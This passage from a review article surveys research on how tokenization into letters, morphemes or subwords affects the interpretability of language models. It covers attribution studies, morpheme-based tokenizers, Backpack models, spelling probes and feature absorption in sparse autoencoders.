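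Letter scores can show conflicting evidence within a word that a single score for the whole word would hide. The Spanish verb *gusta* ("likes") ends in *-a*, like many feminine words, but verbs have no gender. In the convolutional network, the final *a* counted as evidence for "feminine" and the stem *gust* as evidence against it, and the network correctly predicted that gender did not apply. Godin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 243 words that end in *-a* and are not feminine, 44 of which the network had wrongly tagged as feminine. The evidence for "feminine" was about equally strong in the wrongly and the correctly tagged words. The evidence against it differed, but only with borderline statistical significance (p = 0.07).

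These networks are small, and the path from letters to output is short. The study also includes no subword model, so it can't show that letters explain a decision better than tokens would.

### When the split is wrong

*Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) studied subword models using English words that an affix makes negative, such as "uninteresting" and "effortless". The best tokenizer kept the affix as a separate token in 75% of the 2,089 such words in the paper's list, and BERT's did so in only 52%. GPT-4's tokenizer splits *anticlinal* into *antic*, *l* and *inal*, so no token corresponds to *anti-*.

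After two worked examples, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the negated words, Flan-T5 86% and Llama 2 77%. Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between a correct split and a correct answer. When they put a hyphen after the prefix, as in *un-intended*, the affix nearly always became a separate token and all three models improved, with Llama 2 reaching 96%. This suggests that the split matters to some extent, but a hyphen also draws attention to the prefix, so the gain may not come entirely from tokenization.

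A model can also misinterpret a word that has been split into readable units. Truong and colleagues attached negative affixes to invented words, as in *dis-roagly*. The tokenizers separated the affixes correctly, but the models recognised only 43% to 63% of these words as negated. Many errors involved affixes such as *re-* and *di-*, whose meaning depends on the word they are attached to.

Truong and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to Flan-T5. In selected examples where the model classified the sentiment of a word, negative affixes had high scores when they turned a neutral or positive stem negative. They saw no clear pattern when the task was to detect negation. Heatmaps showed high scores on a word's tokens whether it was split well or badly, and Truong and colleagues concluded that the model combines the pieces however the word is split. This fits the accuracy results, but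 the heatmaps cover only a few selected cases, and nobody tested whether deleting the high-scoring tokens changed the answer. Scores on input tokens also cannot show how the pieces combine inside the network.

Even when a model handles a badly split word correctly, a reader who sees a high score on the token *antic* can't tell whether *anti* was responsible. Truong and colleagues mention that better tokenizers might improve interpretability, but they did not test this.

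The heatmaps in Altinok's Turkish study show scores for actual morphemes, but they can't show whether morphemes explain a decision better than subwords. That part of the study compares networks working on characters, words and morphemes. It has no matching network with ordinary subword tokens, only reference scores from BERTurk, a Turkish transformer. For the sentence-level tasks, the character model is also a convolutional network with embeddings learned from scratch, whereas the word and morpheme models are BiLSTMs that start from pretrained embeddings. A cleaner heatmap for morphemes could therefore come from the architecture or the pretraining.

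### Finer scores or larger highlights

The usual test of whether an explanation is faithful is to delete the units it scores highest. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) applied this test to language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For a model with 0.8 billion parameters, removing the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the probability of the chosen answer by 0.66, averaged over several cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 50%. Removing words at random lowered it by 0.20.

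Delaunay repeated the tests with subword tokens as the units, and the faithfulness scores barely changed, staying within 0.03 of those for words. The texts were in English, where many words are single tokens, so the two sets of units overlap heavily. The result might not hold for Turkish or Finnish, and Delaunay did not test letters.

Small units can also be awkward to read. In one invented emergency-room note, leave-one-out gave the second-highest score to "40", which means little without the rest of the blood pressure reading, 68/40.

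Scoring individual letters is also difficult because a word with one letter missing is often still recognisable. When Delaunay introduced typing errors into 20% of the longer content words, only 5% to 17% of the answers on the sentence task changed, depending on the model. These models used subwords, but if a character model were equally tolerant of errors, leave-one-out would give every letter of a decisive word a score near zero. Shapley values avoid this by removing many letters together, but they need far more subsets. Delaunay's limit of 512 subsets per text is enough to cover every subset of nine units, but the 11 letters of "unhappiness" alone have 2,048.

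Removal can also produce text unlike anything in the training data. Amara and colleagues warn that a model may then behave differently because the input is strange rather than because something important is missing. The problem is probably worse for bytes, because removing one of the two bytes that encode the Turkish letter *ö* leaves invalid text.

Readers may want larger units in any case. Zafar and colleagues asked paid online workers to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Some workers saw plain text, while others saw the same texts with the most important 10% highlighted, according to a BERT classifier's attribution scores. The highlights marked either separate words or whole sentences.

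| Highlighting | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Time, Wikipedia (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 2,292 |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 3,134 |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 2,047 |

Workers did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks, and they were also much faster on the Wikipedia articles. Zafar and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the differences in accuracy between words and sentences miss their own threshold (p = 0.03 and p = 0.10, against a limit of 0.017). On the film reviews, workers did better with plain text than with either kind of highlighting. The survey measured accuracy and speed, not which highlights people preferred. It mildly supports the view that larger units help readers, but provides no direct evidence about letters.

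Larger units can also give more consistent explanations. Zafar and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and compared their explanations for film reviews on which both agreed. The top-ranked quarter of sentences was the same for both classifiers in 53% of the reviews, while the top-ranked quarter of tokens was never the same. Part of this gap arises because a review has few sentences, and two rankings of a short list are more likely to match. On the Wikipedia articles, however, explanations were more consistent for tokens than for sentences. If the trend in the film reviews extended to units smaller than tokens, scores for letters would vary even more, but the study did not test this.

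With a character model, a researcher can group letters into morphemes, words or sentences before computing the scores, whichever suits the reader. With a subword model, the researcher can also group tokens into larger units, but cannot divide the token *antic* into *anti* and *c*. Characters therefore have an advantage only in words where a token crosses a morpheme boundary, which is the most common fault in the list of negated words. To use that advantage, the researcher has to get the morpheme boundaries from another source, because a character model does not provide them.

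## Morphemes as units of meaning

Unlike a character model, a morpheme model receives text already split into morphemes, so the premise that the input units mean something to a reader is strongest for morpheme models.

A reader who knows that *cats* relates to *cat* as *dogs* relates to *dog* can interpret the rarer word *sloths*. Treating *-s* as a unit shows what these words share, which fragments chosen by frequency can hide. *From Characters to Words to in Between* (Vania and Lopez, 2017) gives the example of *wants*, which BPE splits into *w* and *ants*, and Morfessor splits into *want* and *s*. An explanation that gave *ants* a high score would confuse people.

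A morpheme is a good unit of explanation if it has the same meaning wherever it occurs and a program can find it in the text. The morphemes in some ordinary words fail one of these conditions.

### Hard cases

The verb *understand* divides into *under* and *stand*, but nobody could work out its meaning from those two words. Linguists disagree about what a morpheme is, so better software can't settle whether to split the verb. If a morpheme must have a meaning, *understand* is a single morpheme. If a form only has to recur and behave consistently, *stand* is a morpheme here too, because the past tense is *understood*, just as *stand* becomes *stood*. A tokenizer that follows the looser definition produces two familiar tokens, and a reader who interprets them separately will get the verb's meaning wrong.

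*Finches* and *cats* contain the same plural in two spellings. Linguists call the underlying unit a morpheme and each of its forms a morph. The morphs of *tries*, for example, are *tri* and *es*, while its morphemes are *try* and *-s*. A program can map *-es* to *-s* with a simple rule, but recovering the original spelling is harder. Murugan's Tamil tokenizer recovers it, while TurkishTokenizer does not always. Turkish suffixes usually change their vowels to match the stem, but *saat* ("hour") is an exception. According to *Morpheus*, TurkishTokenizer converts *saatlerde* ("at the hours") into *saat*, *lar* and *da*, which rejoin as the nonexistent word *saatlarda*.

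*Tries* also shows that one suffix can have two functions. In "she tries" it marks a third-person singular present-tense verb, and in "three tries" it marks a plural noun. Splitting the word gives the same suffix token in both cases. A tokenizer that handles each word separately cannot distinguish the two functions, though a program that reads the whole sentence usually can.

Turkish comes closer to the ideal of one piece for each function. *Evlerimizde* ("in our houses") consists of *ev* ("house"), *ler* (plural), *imiz* ("our") and *de* ("in"), and such suffixes always follow the same order. But *arabaları* can mean "the cars" as the object of a verb, "his or her cars" or "their car". Grammars usually divide it into *araba*, *lar* and *ı* for the first two meanings and into *araba* and *ları* for the third, so a program again needs the rest of the sentence to choose between the divisions.

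In Arabic, the parts of a word are often not next to each other. The root *k-t-b* carries the idea of writing, and the pattern of vowels and extra consonants around it makes *katab* ("wrote"), *takātab* ("wrote to each other") and *kātib* ("writer"). Splitting these words into consecutive pieces cannot separate the root from the pattern. An analyser can still output them as two labels, but some linguists derive Arabic words from other whole words and doubt that speakers use roots at all.

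Other languages also mark grammar in ways that splitting a word cannot isolate. Indonesian forms *anak-anak* ("children") by repeating *anak* ("child"), so neither copy alone expresses the plural. Irish inserts an *h* after the first letter of some words, so *cat* ("cat") becomes *chat* in *mo chat* ("my cat"). *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (Adkins, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of over 35,000 segmented Irish words, which leaves out this change because it happens inside the morpheme.

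### A tokenizer for Turkish morphemes

The tokenizer in *Morpheus* only cuts words and never rewrites them. A small neural network reads a word's letters and estimates, for each gap i between two letters, the probability pᵢ that a morpheme ends there. During training it keeps every possible segmentation in play. For each letter j it computes the probability that exactly k boundaries come before it:

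fⱼ[k] = fⱼ₋₁[k] · (1 − pⱼ₋₁) + fⱼ₋₁[k − 1] · pⱼ₋₁

If the network assigns boundary probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the three gaps between letters in *evde* ("in the house"), the letter *d* belongs to the first morpheme with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, to the second with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, and to a third with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. These values change smoothly with the boundary probabilities, so training can adjust the boundaries gradually. Morfessor supplies example boundaries, and other training goals favor useful word vectors. After training, the network splits each word at definite points, and joining the pieces always restores the word.

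On about 30,000 inflected Turkish words, Morpheus reached a boundary score (F1) of 0.61, compared with 0.44 for byte-level BPE. The score combines how many of the true boundaries a tokenizer finds with how many of its cuts are correct. On a Turkish benchmark, 57% of the distinct tokens that Morpheus produced were valid Turkish words or morphemes, compared with 32% for byte-level BPE. So even a tokenizer designed for morphemes produced many tokens that were neither. In a small test of 50 words, it divided 70% of those with rare roots exactly, but at most 17% of those whose stems change and none of the seven loanwords that break the usual vowel pattern. Three examples show how the tokenizers differ:

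| Word | Correct morphs | Morpheus | TurkishTokenizer | Byte-level BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| köpeğim ("my dog") | köpeğ, im | köpeğ, im | köpek, üm | köp, eğim |
| saatlerde ("at the hours") | saat, ler, de | saatler, de | saat, lar, da | saat, lerde |
| çiçeğin ("of the flower") | çiçeğ, in | çi, çe, ğin | çiçek, ün | çiç, eğin |

In the first row, the BPE token *eğim* happens to be the Turkish word for "slope". TurkishTokenizer recovers the dictionary form *köpek* ("dog") but changes the suffix. Even when divided correctly, *çiçeğin* is ambiguous, because it can also mean "your flower".

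Morpheus produces longer sequences and slows generation compared with BPE. The 2.8% gap in compression comes from two models with 58 million parameters: the Morpheus model needed 1.451 bits per character and the byte-level BPE model 1.411. Both were trained on the same number of tokens, but Morpheus tokens are shorter, so its model was trained on 624 million characters of text and the BPE model on 815 million. This may explain part of the difference. Each model was also trained only once. An earlier version of the paper ranked Morpheus first among reversible tokenizers, but that version dropped punctuation, so its model had less to predict.

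The same network gives each word a vector of 320 numbers, and these vectors are very good for finding words with the same root. In a test with 120 word families, Morpheus scored 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for BGE-M3, a multilingual search model, and 0.38 for BERTurk. The comparison favours Morpheus because it was explicitly trained to give words with the same root similar vectors.

That training also removed most of the grammatical information. A probe for telling singular from plural scored 0.59 on the Morpheus vectors, where always choosing the more common answer would score 0.52. A probe for grammatical case scored 0.22, against a baseline of 0.20. On BERTurk's vectors, the probes scored 0.95 and 0.89. Number and case were therefore much easier to decode from BERTurk, which works on subword tokens, than from a network designed around morphemes. The training goal is the likely cause,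 though BERTurk is also a much larger model. Still, the result shows that readable input pieces don't guarantee that a model's internal states will be easy to decode.

### Do models need morpheme boundaries?

If models relied on morphemes to interpret words, they should do worse when a tokenizer splits a morpheme. The effect should be largest in agglutinative languages such as Turkish. Language models do tend to perform worse in these languages than in fusional languages such as English, which combine several grammatical functions in one ending. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, tested whether misplaced boundaries explain the gap. Their measure, MorphScore, checks one boundary per word, usually between the stem and its ending. A tokenizer scores 1 if it splits the word there and 0 if it splits it only elsewhere. Words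 it keeps whole are excluded.

Across 22 languages, the average score was 66% for agglutinative languages and 53% for fusional ones, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The scores did not correlate significantly with how well models predicted text. Arnett and Bergen concluded that training data was the more likely cause. Some languages need up to five times as many bytes as English for the same content, so corpora of similar size can hold very different amounts of information. In models whose training data was scaled to correct for this, the performance gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077).

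*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) disputes both conclusions. The models with corrected data also had different tokenizers, larger vocabularies and a different set of languages, any of which could have narrowed the gap. Prediction scores are also hard to compare across languages. "Do you know how to play chess?" and "Can you play chess?" can both translate the same Spanish sentence, but a model may predict one more accurately than the other.

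Their criticism of MorphScore matters more for interpretability. A tokenizer that cuts *gathered* into eight letters gets a perfect score, because one of its seven cuts falls before *-ed*. MorphScore also excludes boundaries between suffixes, which tokenizers miss more often. On Hungarian words with at least three morphemes, the tokenizer Poelman and colleagues tested found 71% of the boundaries between stem and suffix but only 44% of those between suffixes. The Finnish figures were 37% and 20%. Misplacing the cut between two short suffixes can make both unrecognisable.

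In a replication, *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025) fixed one of these problems by adding a score for precision, the share of a tokenizer's cuts that are correct. This score penalises cutting a word into letters. They then compared alignment with the published results of several multilingual models on seven tasks. Alignment explained 2.4% of the variation in performance when they measured it by the share of true boundaries found, and 0.5% when they measured it by precision. Better alignment went with slightly worse results.

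The replication still treats everything after the stem as one suffix, so it does not test chains like *-ler-imiz-de*. Arnett and colleagues also had to leave out Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic, where too few words divide into a stem and an ending, and Chinese, which has few endings. They excluded irregular forms too, because their method compares a word with its dictionary form. For the Afrikaans verb *is*, whose infinitive is *wees*, it would have identified *-s* as the stem. The largest test is therefore missing the languages and words where morphemes are hardest to find, and Arnett and colleagues do not regard its result as conclusive.

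Other studies differ on how much aligning tokens with morphemes matters. Adkins and colleagues cite several in which dividing text at morpheme boundaries before tokenization improved results. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025), which they also cite, covered Telugu and other languages and found that the choice of tokenizer affected performance more than alignment did. In Adkins and colleagues' own tests on Irish, the best tokenizer scored only about 41% for alignment, and the algorithm that aligned best, Unigram, also produced the most tokens.

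An older experiment by Vania and Lopez suggests a way to reconcile some of these findings. They trained small recurrent networks on ten languages and found that BPE pieces always gave better predictions than Morfessor's. But none of their character models matched a model given full human-made morphological analyses, even when the character models had about ten times as much training data. An analysis of *tries* includes its dictionary form, person, number and tense, whereas a segmentation only shows where to cut the word. Models may benefit from this extra information, while the position of the cuts may make little difference.

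None of these studies measured interpretability, but a weak link between morpheme alignment and performance is consistent with Truong and colleagues' finding that correctly splitting negated English words did not reliably lead to a correct answer. A model that handles words about equally well whether or not they are split at morpheme boundaries is probably building its own representation of each word. In that case, morpheme tokens would make the model's input easier to understand, but not necessarily its computation.

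### Chinese characters and the Backpack model

Chinese allows a more natural test, because most of its characters are morphemes. The word 士兵 ("soldier") combines 士 ("man" or "warrior") with 兵 ("arms"). A model that reads Chinese one character at a time mostly receives morphemes, without a segmenter. However, the meanings of some words don't follow from their characters. 东西 ("thing") combines the characters for "east" and "west", much as *understand* combines "under" and "stand", and 沙发 (*shāfā*, "sofa") uses "sand" and "send out" only for their sound.

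Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, trained such a model with an architecture intended to be interpretable. The design comes from Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*. A Backpack stores k vectors for each unit in its vocabulary, called sense vectors, with k usually set to 16. Unlike a transformer's hidden states, these vectors stay the same in every context. The model's representation at position i is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the units up to that point:

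oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the unit at position j, and the weight αₗᵢⱼ is never negative. The output matrix converts oᵢ into a score for each vocabulary entry. If e_w is the part of that matrix for entry w, its score is

Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ (e_w · C(xⱼ)ₗ).

The product in brackets does not depend on the context, so a researcher can list the entries that a sense makes more likely, and the list holds for every sentence. Context changes only the weight on the sense. An ordinary transformer computes these weights, so a Backpack shows what each unit contributed but not why it received that weight.

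Hewitt and colleagues describe a Backpack's sense vectors as aspects of how a word helps to predict other words, so the term "sense" is somewhat misleading. A dictionary gives a word one sense for each of its meanings, whereas a Backpack gives every unit the same number of vectors and learns what they represent during training. For the English word *science*, one vector favours *fiction* and *denial*, another *replication* and *citation*, and another *settled*, but these are not different meanings of *science*. Vectors in the same numbered position also tend to have a similar function for different words. Sense 3, for example, favours likely next pieces, such as *cutter* after *pizza* and *rate* after *interest*.

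The Chinese model had 134 million parameters and predicted text almost as well as a comparable transformer with 104 million. Its senses also specialised. Sense 10 favours characters that complete a word, so its top characters for 进 ("enter") include 入 and 攻, which make 进入 ("enter") and 进攻 ("attack"). Sense 12 favours related meanings. Its top characters for 天 ("sky" or "day") include "early" and "night", which are plausible, but those for 进 include "carpet" and "eddy" as well as "step".

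Sun and Hewitt then asked how characters combine inside words. For each word, they measured each character's share of the weight and how much that share varied between contexts. In four-character idioms, 85% of the shares stayed within 10% of their average, compared with 70% in compounds of meaningful characters and 61% in loanwords. The model thus seems to build many words from a fixed mixture of character senses. However, the mixture is most stable for idioms, whose meaning is often hard to guess from the characters, so a stable mixture does not mean that each character contributes its own meaning.

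The character vectors also captured only part of a word's meaning. When Sun and Hewitt averaged the character vectors for one sense, the similarity between the resulting word vectors correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.38 and 0.43 on two tests. The transformer's character embeddings reached 0.23 and 0.33. Older methods that learn a vector for each whole word reached up to 0.56 and 0.63.

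Because the senses are fixed, researchers can also edit them. Sun and Hewitt tried to reduce gender bias in words for professions by weakening sense 15 of one character in each word. They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after several prompts and divided the larger by the smaller, so an unbiased model would score 1:

| Word | Edited character | Original | Sense 15 halved | Sense 15 removed |
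|---|---|---|---|---|
| 士兵 (soldier) | 兵 (arms) | 58.1 | 35.0 | 21.3 |
| 警察 (police) | 警 (alert) | 23.6 | 14.9 | 9.5 |
| 演员 (actor) | 演 (act) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

The edit removes well over half of the measured bias for "soldier", although the likelier pronoun is still about 21 times as probable as the other. The edit has much less effect on words that were less biased to begin with, and its effect is less predictable than the formula suggests. Removing sense 15 from both characters of a word helped less than removing it from one. Sun and Hewitt initially identified sense 3 as the largest source of bias, but reducing it helped only with "police". They suspect that gender information is spread over several senses.

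In another experiment, Sun and Hewitt changed how much each character in 沙滩 ("beach") counted, keeping the word's total weight the same. Quadrupling the weight of 沙 ("sand") made 粒 ("grain") 1.74 times as likely to follow and 海 ("sea") 0.62 times as likely. Quadrupling the weight of 滩 ("beach" or "shore") instead made "sea" 1.24 times as likely and "grain" 0.55 times as likely. Here the characters act as morphemes should, each adding a recognisable part of the meaning. The method would make no sense for 沙发 ("sofa"), where 沙 is used only for its sound, and Sun and Hewitt have no solution for such words.

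Most of the interpretability in these experiments comes from the architecture. The transformer that Sun and Hewitt used for comparison read the same characters but had no fixed senses to inspect or edit, while the English Backpack had them even though it used GPT-2's subword tokens. Sun and Hewitt judge that words represented through characters are less interpretable than the senses learned by word-level models, particularly for idioms. They expect larger models with more senses to reduce the difference.

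## What subword models know about spelling

In the Chinese Backpack, Sun and Hewitt edited characters that the model had received as input. A subword model receives only an integer for each token, so researchers have to extract a word's spelling from the network's vectors, if the network has learned it at all. The case for characters is strongest here, because anyone can read a word's spelling off a character model's input.

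### How a network learns letters it never sees

Two studies from 2022 found that subword models learn some spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter, and the probes did better on larger models. Itzhak and Levy tried to reconstruct whole spellings from embeddings and partly succeeded. Neither study investigated in depth where this knowledge comes from.

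Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, repeated the letter probe, then altered the training text and the tokenizer to find where models' knowledge of spelling comes from. The earlier probe could score well from token length alone, because a ten-letter token is more likely to contain an *e* than a three-letter token. They first corrected this by comparing tokens of equal length, half with the letter and half without, so that guessing would score 50%.

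| Model | Accuracy of the letter probe |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 75.5% |
| BERT | 67.1% |
| nanoGPT | 66.7% |
| BERT-Tiny | 60.8% |

Kaushal and Mahowald had reported higher figures for the first three models, but according to Sato and Sasano those apply only to the letter *z*. The probe worked better on short tokens than on long ones, which people can more easily read as words. On nanoGPT it scored 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

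Sato and Sasano ran their other experiments on nanoGPT, which they trained themselves. In one, they replaced every letter of the training text with a random letter, choosing a new one each time. A model with whole-word tokens then scored exactly 50%. A model with BPE tokens still scored 58.2%, although the text no longer contained any language, so the tokenizer itself must reveal something about letters.

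The earlier BPE example shows how. Its first four merges are *e + s*, *es + s*, *u + n* and *n + ess*. If a word contains *u* followed by *ness*, the third merge uses up the *n* before the fourth can apply, leaving *un, ess*. Inside a word, the token *u* therefore never comes directly before *n* or *ness*, whereas the token *a* can come before either. A network that learns to predict tokens will pick up this pattern, which *n* and *ness* share because both start with the letter *n*.

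To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer containing every string of one to three letters and set its merge rules themselves. On random letters, the probe scored 62.4%. Its score fell to 50.1% when they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which erased the traces of the merge rules.

English spelling adds further clues. The letters *ck* rarely begin a word and tend to follow a short vowel, so one piece of a word limits which letters the next can contain. Sato and Sasano tested this with a tokenizer that cuts words every three letters instead of using merge rules, turning *enterprise* into *ent, erp, ris, e*. The probe scored 80.3% on tokens from inside words and 50.1% on tokens that begin a word, which have no earlier piece to constrain them.

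Other clues come from meaning and grammar. *Slip*, *slide* and *slope* share their first letters and an idea of sliding, so their embeddings may lie close together. Many plural nouns share a final *-s*. Using whole words as tokens rules out any influence of the tokenizer, and in that setting the probe scored 61.2% on ordinary text. Its score fell by three to four percentage points when it could not rely on shared letter pairs, and by about as much when Sato and Sasano removed grammatical endings from the training text. Some of a subword model's information about letters therefore seems to come from morphemes.

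These experiments used one small model and only English. The training text may also have contained word lists or spelling rules, which would teach letters directly. A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information it encodes about letters.

### From a few letters to a whole spelling

A probe can score above 50% on a model that cannot spell. CUTE, a benchmark that Edman, Schmid and Fraser published in 2024, tests whether language models know what strings are made of and can manipulate characters and words. According to Sato and Sasano, the models were fairly good at recognising whether one string contains another, but often failed to insert or reorder characters correctly.

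In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) studied how such abilities develop during training. The title refers to a well-known failure in which models miscount the *r*s in "strawberry". They trained small transformers with 10 million parameters on 19 artificial tasks. Seven of the tasks, such as reversing a sentence's word order, involve only whole words. The other twelve mostly require working with letters. For example, removing every *r* from "Strawberries are red and sweet" gives "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet".

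The vocabulary was artificial too. It held single characters and words of four, six or eight random letters, and its size ranged from 256 to 32,768 entries. When a task altered a word, the tokenizer encoded the result as single characters, so the model could learn a token's spelling only by comparing inputs with outputs over many examples.

The models learned the word tasks easily. On the character tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly, and the rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or its words were longer. Cosma and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, which describes how a network of links becomes connected. Imagine a point for each token and each letter, with a link wherever the model has learned that the token contains the letter. The first links form isolated clusters. Past a certain number, most clusters join up, and the model can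 apply a task to words it has not practised it on. The theory predicts that the time until this happens grows in proportion to

√(|V| · k),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and k the number of letters per word. Between the smallest vocabulary with four-letter words and the largest with eight-letter words, this is a factor of 16. When Cosma and colleagues rescaled the training times by this formula, the points at which the models began to succeed roughly coincided.

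Part of the suddenness could come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct only if every character matched. A model that gets each character right 90% of the time would produce a flawless 30-character sentence about 4% of the time. At 99% per character, it would succeed 74% of the time. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching affects the curves, but say softer measures turn upwards at the same points.

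Their result need not conflict with that of Sato and Sasano, who could read some information about letters from embeddings early in training, because the two studies measured different things. Sato and Sasano's probe needed only a slight statistical trace of one letter, whereas the character tasks require all the letters in the right order. The random words also lack the merge rules, spelling patterns and meanings from which Sato and Sasano's model picked up information about letters. Yet even with real sentences from Wikipedia and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the small plain model never learned the character tasks.

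Cosma and colleagues then added a module with one million parameters that lets each token attend to its own letters. The model still read and wrote ordinary tokens, but it learned the character tasks early, and the size of the vocabulary no longer mattered. The module worked best when the letters entered at a middle layer. The tests so far have been small, but they suggest that a model can access letters directly without using them as its main units.

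### Spelling words out for a subword model

A model may also know more about letters than its ordinary tokens let it use. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) examines what text-only models know about pronunciation. In one test, a probe had to tell from a model's hidden states whether two words rhyme. The test used 200 rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ, such as *night* and *kite*, so that the probe could not simply compare endings. It also used 200 pairs that do not rhyme.

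They then kept the models the same but put slashes between the letters, so that *boy* became *b/o/y* and the tokenizer had to process each letter separately. The accuracies below are from the best of six layers, spread from the embeddings to the output.

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Letters separated by slashes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 72.4% | 83.9% |
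| Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| ByT5-base (bytes) | 81.0% | not tested |

ByT5-base, a byte-level model from Google with 580 million parameters, matched the much larger Mistral and Llama models when those models received ordinary tokens. This supports the view that small units make some information easier to decode. But the four largest subword models outperformed ByT5-base when their input was spelled out. They had learned how letters relate to sounds even though they were trained on subwords, but had less opportunity to apply this knowledge when given whole tokens.

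The slashes also lengthen the input, which gives the network more positions to compute with, so finer units may not account for the whole gain. Splitting lowered accuracy in the embeddings from over 71% to 56% for both Llama models, presumably because the probe read only the last token, which was now a single letter. The improvement appeared in later layers, after attention had combined the letters. Liao and Shi present the slashes as a diagnostic and suggest that a tokenizer based on syllables might suit pronunciation better than one based on characters.

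### A feature that seems to mean "starts with S"

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. Spelling is a good way to test sparse autoencoders because nobody can dispute whether a word starts with *s*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports such a test on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, using sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for it. The researchers prompted the model for the first letter of single-token words, which it usually gave correctly, and examined the hidden state at each word.

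An autoencoder for layer 3 had about 16,000 features, with an average of 59 active at a time. Feature 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with *s*, and its F1 score on this task was 0.81. Someone browsing words that activate it would probably label it "starts with S" without checking further.

But feature 6510 did not activate on the word *short*, even though the model could still output the word's first letter and a linear probe could still find the *s* in its hidden state. Feature 1085 activated instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", and seems to represent that word specifically.

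Chanin and colleagues showed that feature 1085 indicated the *s* in *short* in place of feature 6510. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. However, it was about five times as active on *short* as feature 6510 was on other words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the hidden state. They then set individual features to zero and measured the change in the difference between the correct letter's score and the average score of the other letters. Removing feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. After they deleted the "starts with S" part of feature 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect.

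They call this feature absorption, because the feature for a specific word has absorbed the general one. It follows from how sparse autoencoders learn. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word *short*, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The hidden state for *short* is s + w. For simplicity, the state for any other word with an initial *s* is just s. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of autoencoders that differ in a number δ between 0 and 1:

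- Feature 1 measures the hidden state along s − δw and contributes s to the output.
- Feature 2 measures it along w and contributes w + δs.

For *short*, the two features have activations of 1 − δ and 1. The output is

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w,

which is exactly right for every δ. But the total activation is 2 − δ, and training penalises activation in order to keep few features active. The cheapest solution is therefore δ = 1, where feature 1 is silent on *short* and feature 2 supplies the *s*. On other words, feature 1 works normally, which makes the exception hard to notice.

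In a simulation with artificial data, a general property occurred in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. By the formula, absorption lowers the average activation from 0.30 to 0.25 without reducing accuracy. The autoencoder in the simulation learned the absorbed solution.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on real models, including several hundred for Gemma and others for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in autoencoders with more features or fewer active ones, and no setting removed it. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. The count also stops at layer 17, because by about layer 18 attention has moved information about the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer,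 and changes at the word's position no longer affect that answer. Researchers still use this first-letter task, and *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it to measure absorption in a newer autoencoder design.

The problem also limits interventions. When Chanin and colleagues turned off the feature for a word's first letter and turned on the one for another letter, the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. A readable label can be a poor guide to how the network uses a feature, just as a readable name can be a poor guide to how it uses an input token.

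Working on characters would help with spelling here, but it would not make sparse autoencoders reliable in general. In a character model, nobody needs an autoencoder to find a word's first letter, because the letter is in the input. But the derivation of absorption doesn't involve tokens. It only requires that one property always comes with another, so in an autoencoder trained on a character model, a feature for a particular plural noun could absorb a feature for plurals in the same way.

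### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of how a subword model handles characters. It is an Anthropic study of how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. For example, if the width is 40 characters, the first line of the Gettysburg Address is "Four score and seven years ago our", which is 34 characters long. The next word, *fathers*, takes up eight characters including the space, and only six remain.

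Predicting the line break requires the number of characters in the current line, the line width, and the length of the next word. The model's input is a series of integers for tokens of different lengths, and it states none of these quantities. Yet by the third line of a text, the model predicts the breaks correctly with high probability, for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

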